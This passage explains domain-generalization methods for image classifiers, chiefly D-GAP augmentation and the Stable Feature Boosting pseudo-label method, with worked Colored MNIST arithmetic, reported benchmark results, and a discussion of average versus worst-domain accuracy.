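In *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same group replaced the random mixing of amplitudes with a rule that mixes in more of the other image at frequencies where the loss responds more strongly to a change in amplitude. They report gains over generic methods of 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17 and 5.6 on BirdCalls. These are smaller than the gains of 3.0, 4.9 and 6.4 reported for the earlier method, but the later comparison included more competing methods. A strong response shows that the network relies on a frequency, but that frequency could come from a scanner or a tumour, so the rule can't separate reliance that will fail in a new domain from reliance that will continue to help.

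### Relearning what a feature means in the new domain

Augmentation determines during training how the classifier will use each feature. Another approach is to keep the unstable features and learn how they relate to the label in each new domain. In the two-feature model, a classifier that accounted for the reversal of the domain feature (m = −2) would be right 98.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for one that kept using the feature as in training.

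Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to recover such information without any labels from the new domain. They call a feature stable if its relationship with the label, P(Y | X_S), is the same in every domain, and unstable if the relationship varies. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, works as follows:

1. In the training domains, learn a classifier that uses only stable features X_S, for example with IRM, and separate out the unstable features X_U.
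2. Apply the stable classifier to unlabelled images from the new domain. Its predictions serve as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct the second classifier for errors in the pseudo-labels, and combine it with the stable one.

Step 3 has to leave out the stable features, because a classifier that included them could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and would learn nothing about the unstable features.

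The correction requires that X_S and X_U be independent given the label within the new domain. The mistakes in the pseudo-labels are then unrelated to the unstable features. Let ε₁ be the share of class 1 that gets the right pseudo-label, and ε₀ the same share for class 0. The true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where Ŷ is the pseudo-label. The two accuracies can be estimated without labels if the stable classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predictions of 75% come true 75% of the time.

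For example, suppose that in the test domain of Colored MNIST the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and 90% of the red images belong to class 1. The method draws each pseudo-label at random using the stable classifier's probability, so 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the pseudo-labels are right. Among the red images, 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60% then have pseudo-label 1. The correction gives (0.60 + 0.625 − 1)/(1.25 − 1) = 0.90, which is the true figure. The method then adds the log-odds from shape and colour and subtracts the prior log-odds to avoid counting the prior twice. The combined classifier is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the stable classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels.

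In theory, any stable classifier that is better than chance is good enough, given unlimited unlabelled data. But if it is only slightly better than chance, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies sampling errors.

On Colored MNIST with colour reversed, Eastwood and colleagues report 27.9% accuracy for ordinary training, 69.7% for IRM and 88.1% for their method. A network trained on labelled images from the test domain reached 89.9%. The gains on PACS were smaller. On sketches, the method scored 69.7% before adaptation and 71.8% after, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. Training the ordinary network on its own pseudo-labels lowered its accuracy to 63.1%. On Camelyon17, all methods performed similarly once properly tuned. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) uses the same approach to classify graphs, which are sets of connected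 points.

The independence condition can't be dropped in general. Suppose X_S and X_U are independent coin flips. In one domain, the label is 1 if both are heads, and in another it is 1 if X_S is heads and X_U is tails. The relationship between X_S and the label is the same in both domains, and so are the unlabelled data, so a classifier can't use them to tell which rule applies. The condition could fail in chest X-rays if a heavy patient's body makes an opacity fainter and also changes the image's contrast, which would link the two features within each diagnosis. The method still reached 88.6% on artificial data that violated the condition, but the researchers don't yet know which weaker condition would be enough.

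Finding a stable classifier is probably even harder. IRM can fail when there are fewer training domains than domain features, and if the classifier relies on information about the scanner, training a second classifier on its pseudo-labels would reproduce the same mistake. The method also needs a batch of images from the new hospital before it can adapt, so it can't improve the prediction for the first patient there.

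### Average accuracy or the worst domain?

Researchers often disagree about which features to keep because they have different goals. Gao and colleagues aim for good average performance, whereas many researchers who study invariance aim for good performance in the worst domain that could occur.

Suppose that in the two-feature model, the domain feature has its training strength (m = 2) in most new domains and is reversed (m = −2) in the rest. The classifier trained at m = 2 then has a higher average accuracy than the object feature alone (84.1%) if fewer than about 16% of domains are reversed. If the classifier gives the domain feature half the weight of the object feature, this threshold rises to about 26%. But if the goal is accuracy in the worst domain, ignoring the domain feature is better even if only one domain is reversed.

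Habitat would pass the test for average accuracy but could fail the test for accuracy on the worst domain. A classifier that relied on the forest would make mistakes at a Guatemalan wildlife park with elephants, but few cameras are in such parks. An ecologist who surveys hundreds of sites might accept errors at one. Correct diagnoses at other hospitals don't make up for a hospital's own wrong ones, so a developer of a medical classifier has more reason to care about the worst domain. Nastl and Hardt's results are also less surprising when the goal is average accuracy, since a non-causal feature that usually helps will raise the average.

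An intermediate goal, from earlier work by Eastwood and colleagues, is for a classifier to do well in a new domain with a probability that the user chooses. A lower probability allows the classifier to use more features. Stable Feature Boosting is designed to avoid this choice by using a feature one way in domains where it helps and the opposite way in domains where its relationship to the label is reversed.

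### Knowledge that the training data don't supply

Someone still has to decide which features are robust or stable. In a small set of training domains, habitat and a scanner's mark can look the same statistically, because both vary between domains and both predict the label. Gao and colleagues relied on facts outside the data, such as where elephants live and how laboratories stain tissue. Eastwood and colleagues assume that the stable features' relationship to the label will remain the same in unsampled domains, and that the independence condition holds. Training domains can provide evidence against either assumption but can't guarantee that it will hold in a new domain, such as another hospital.
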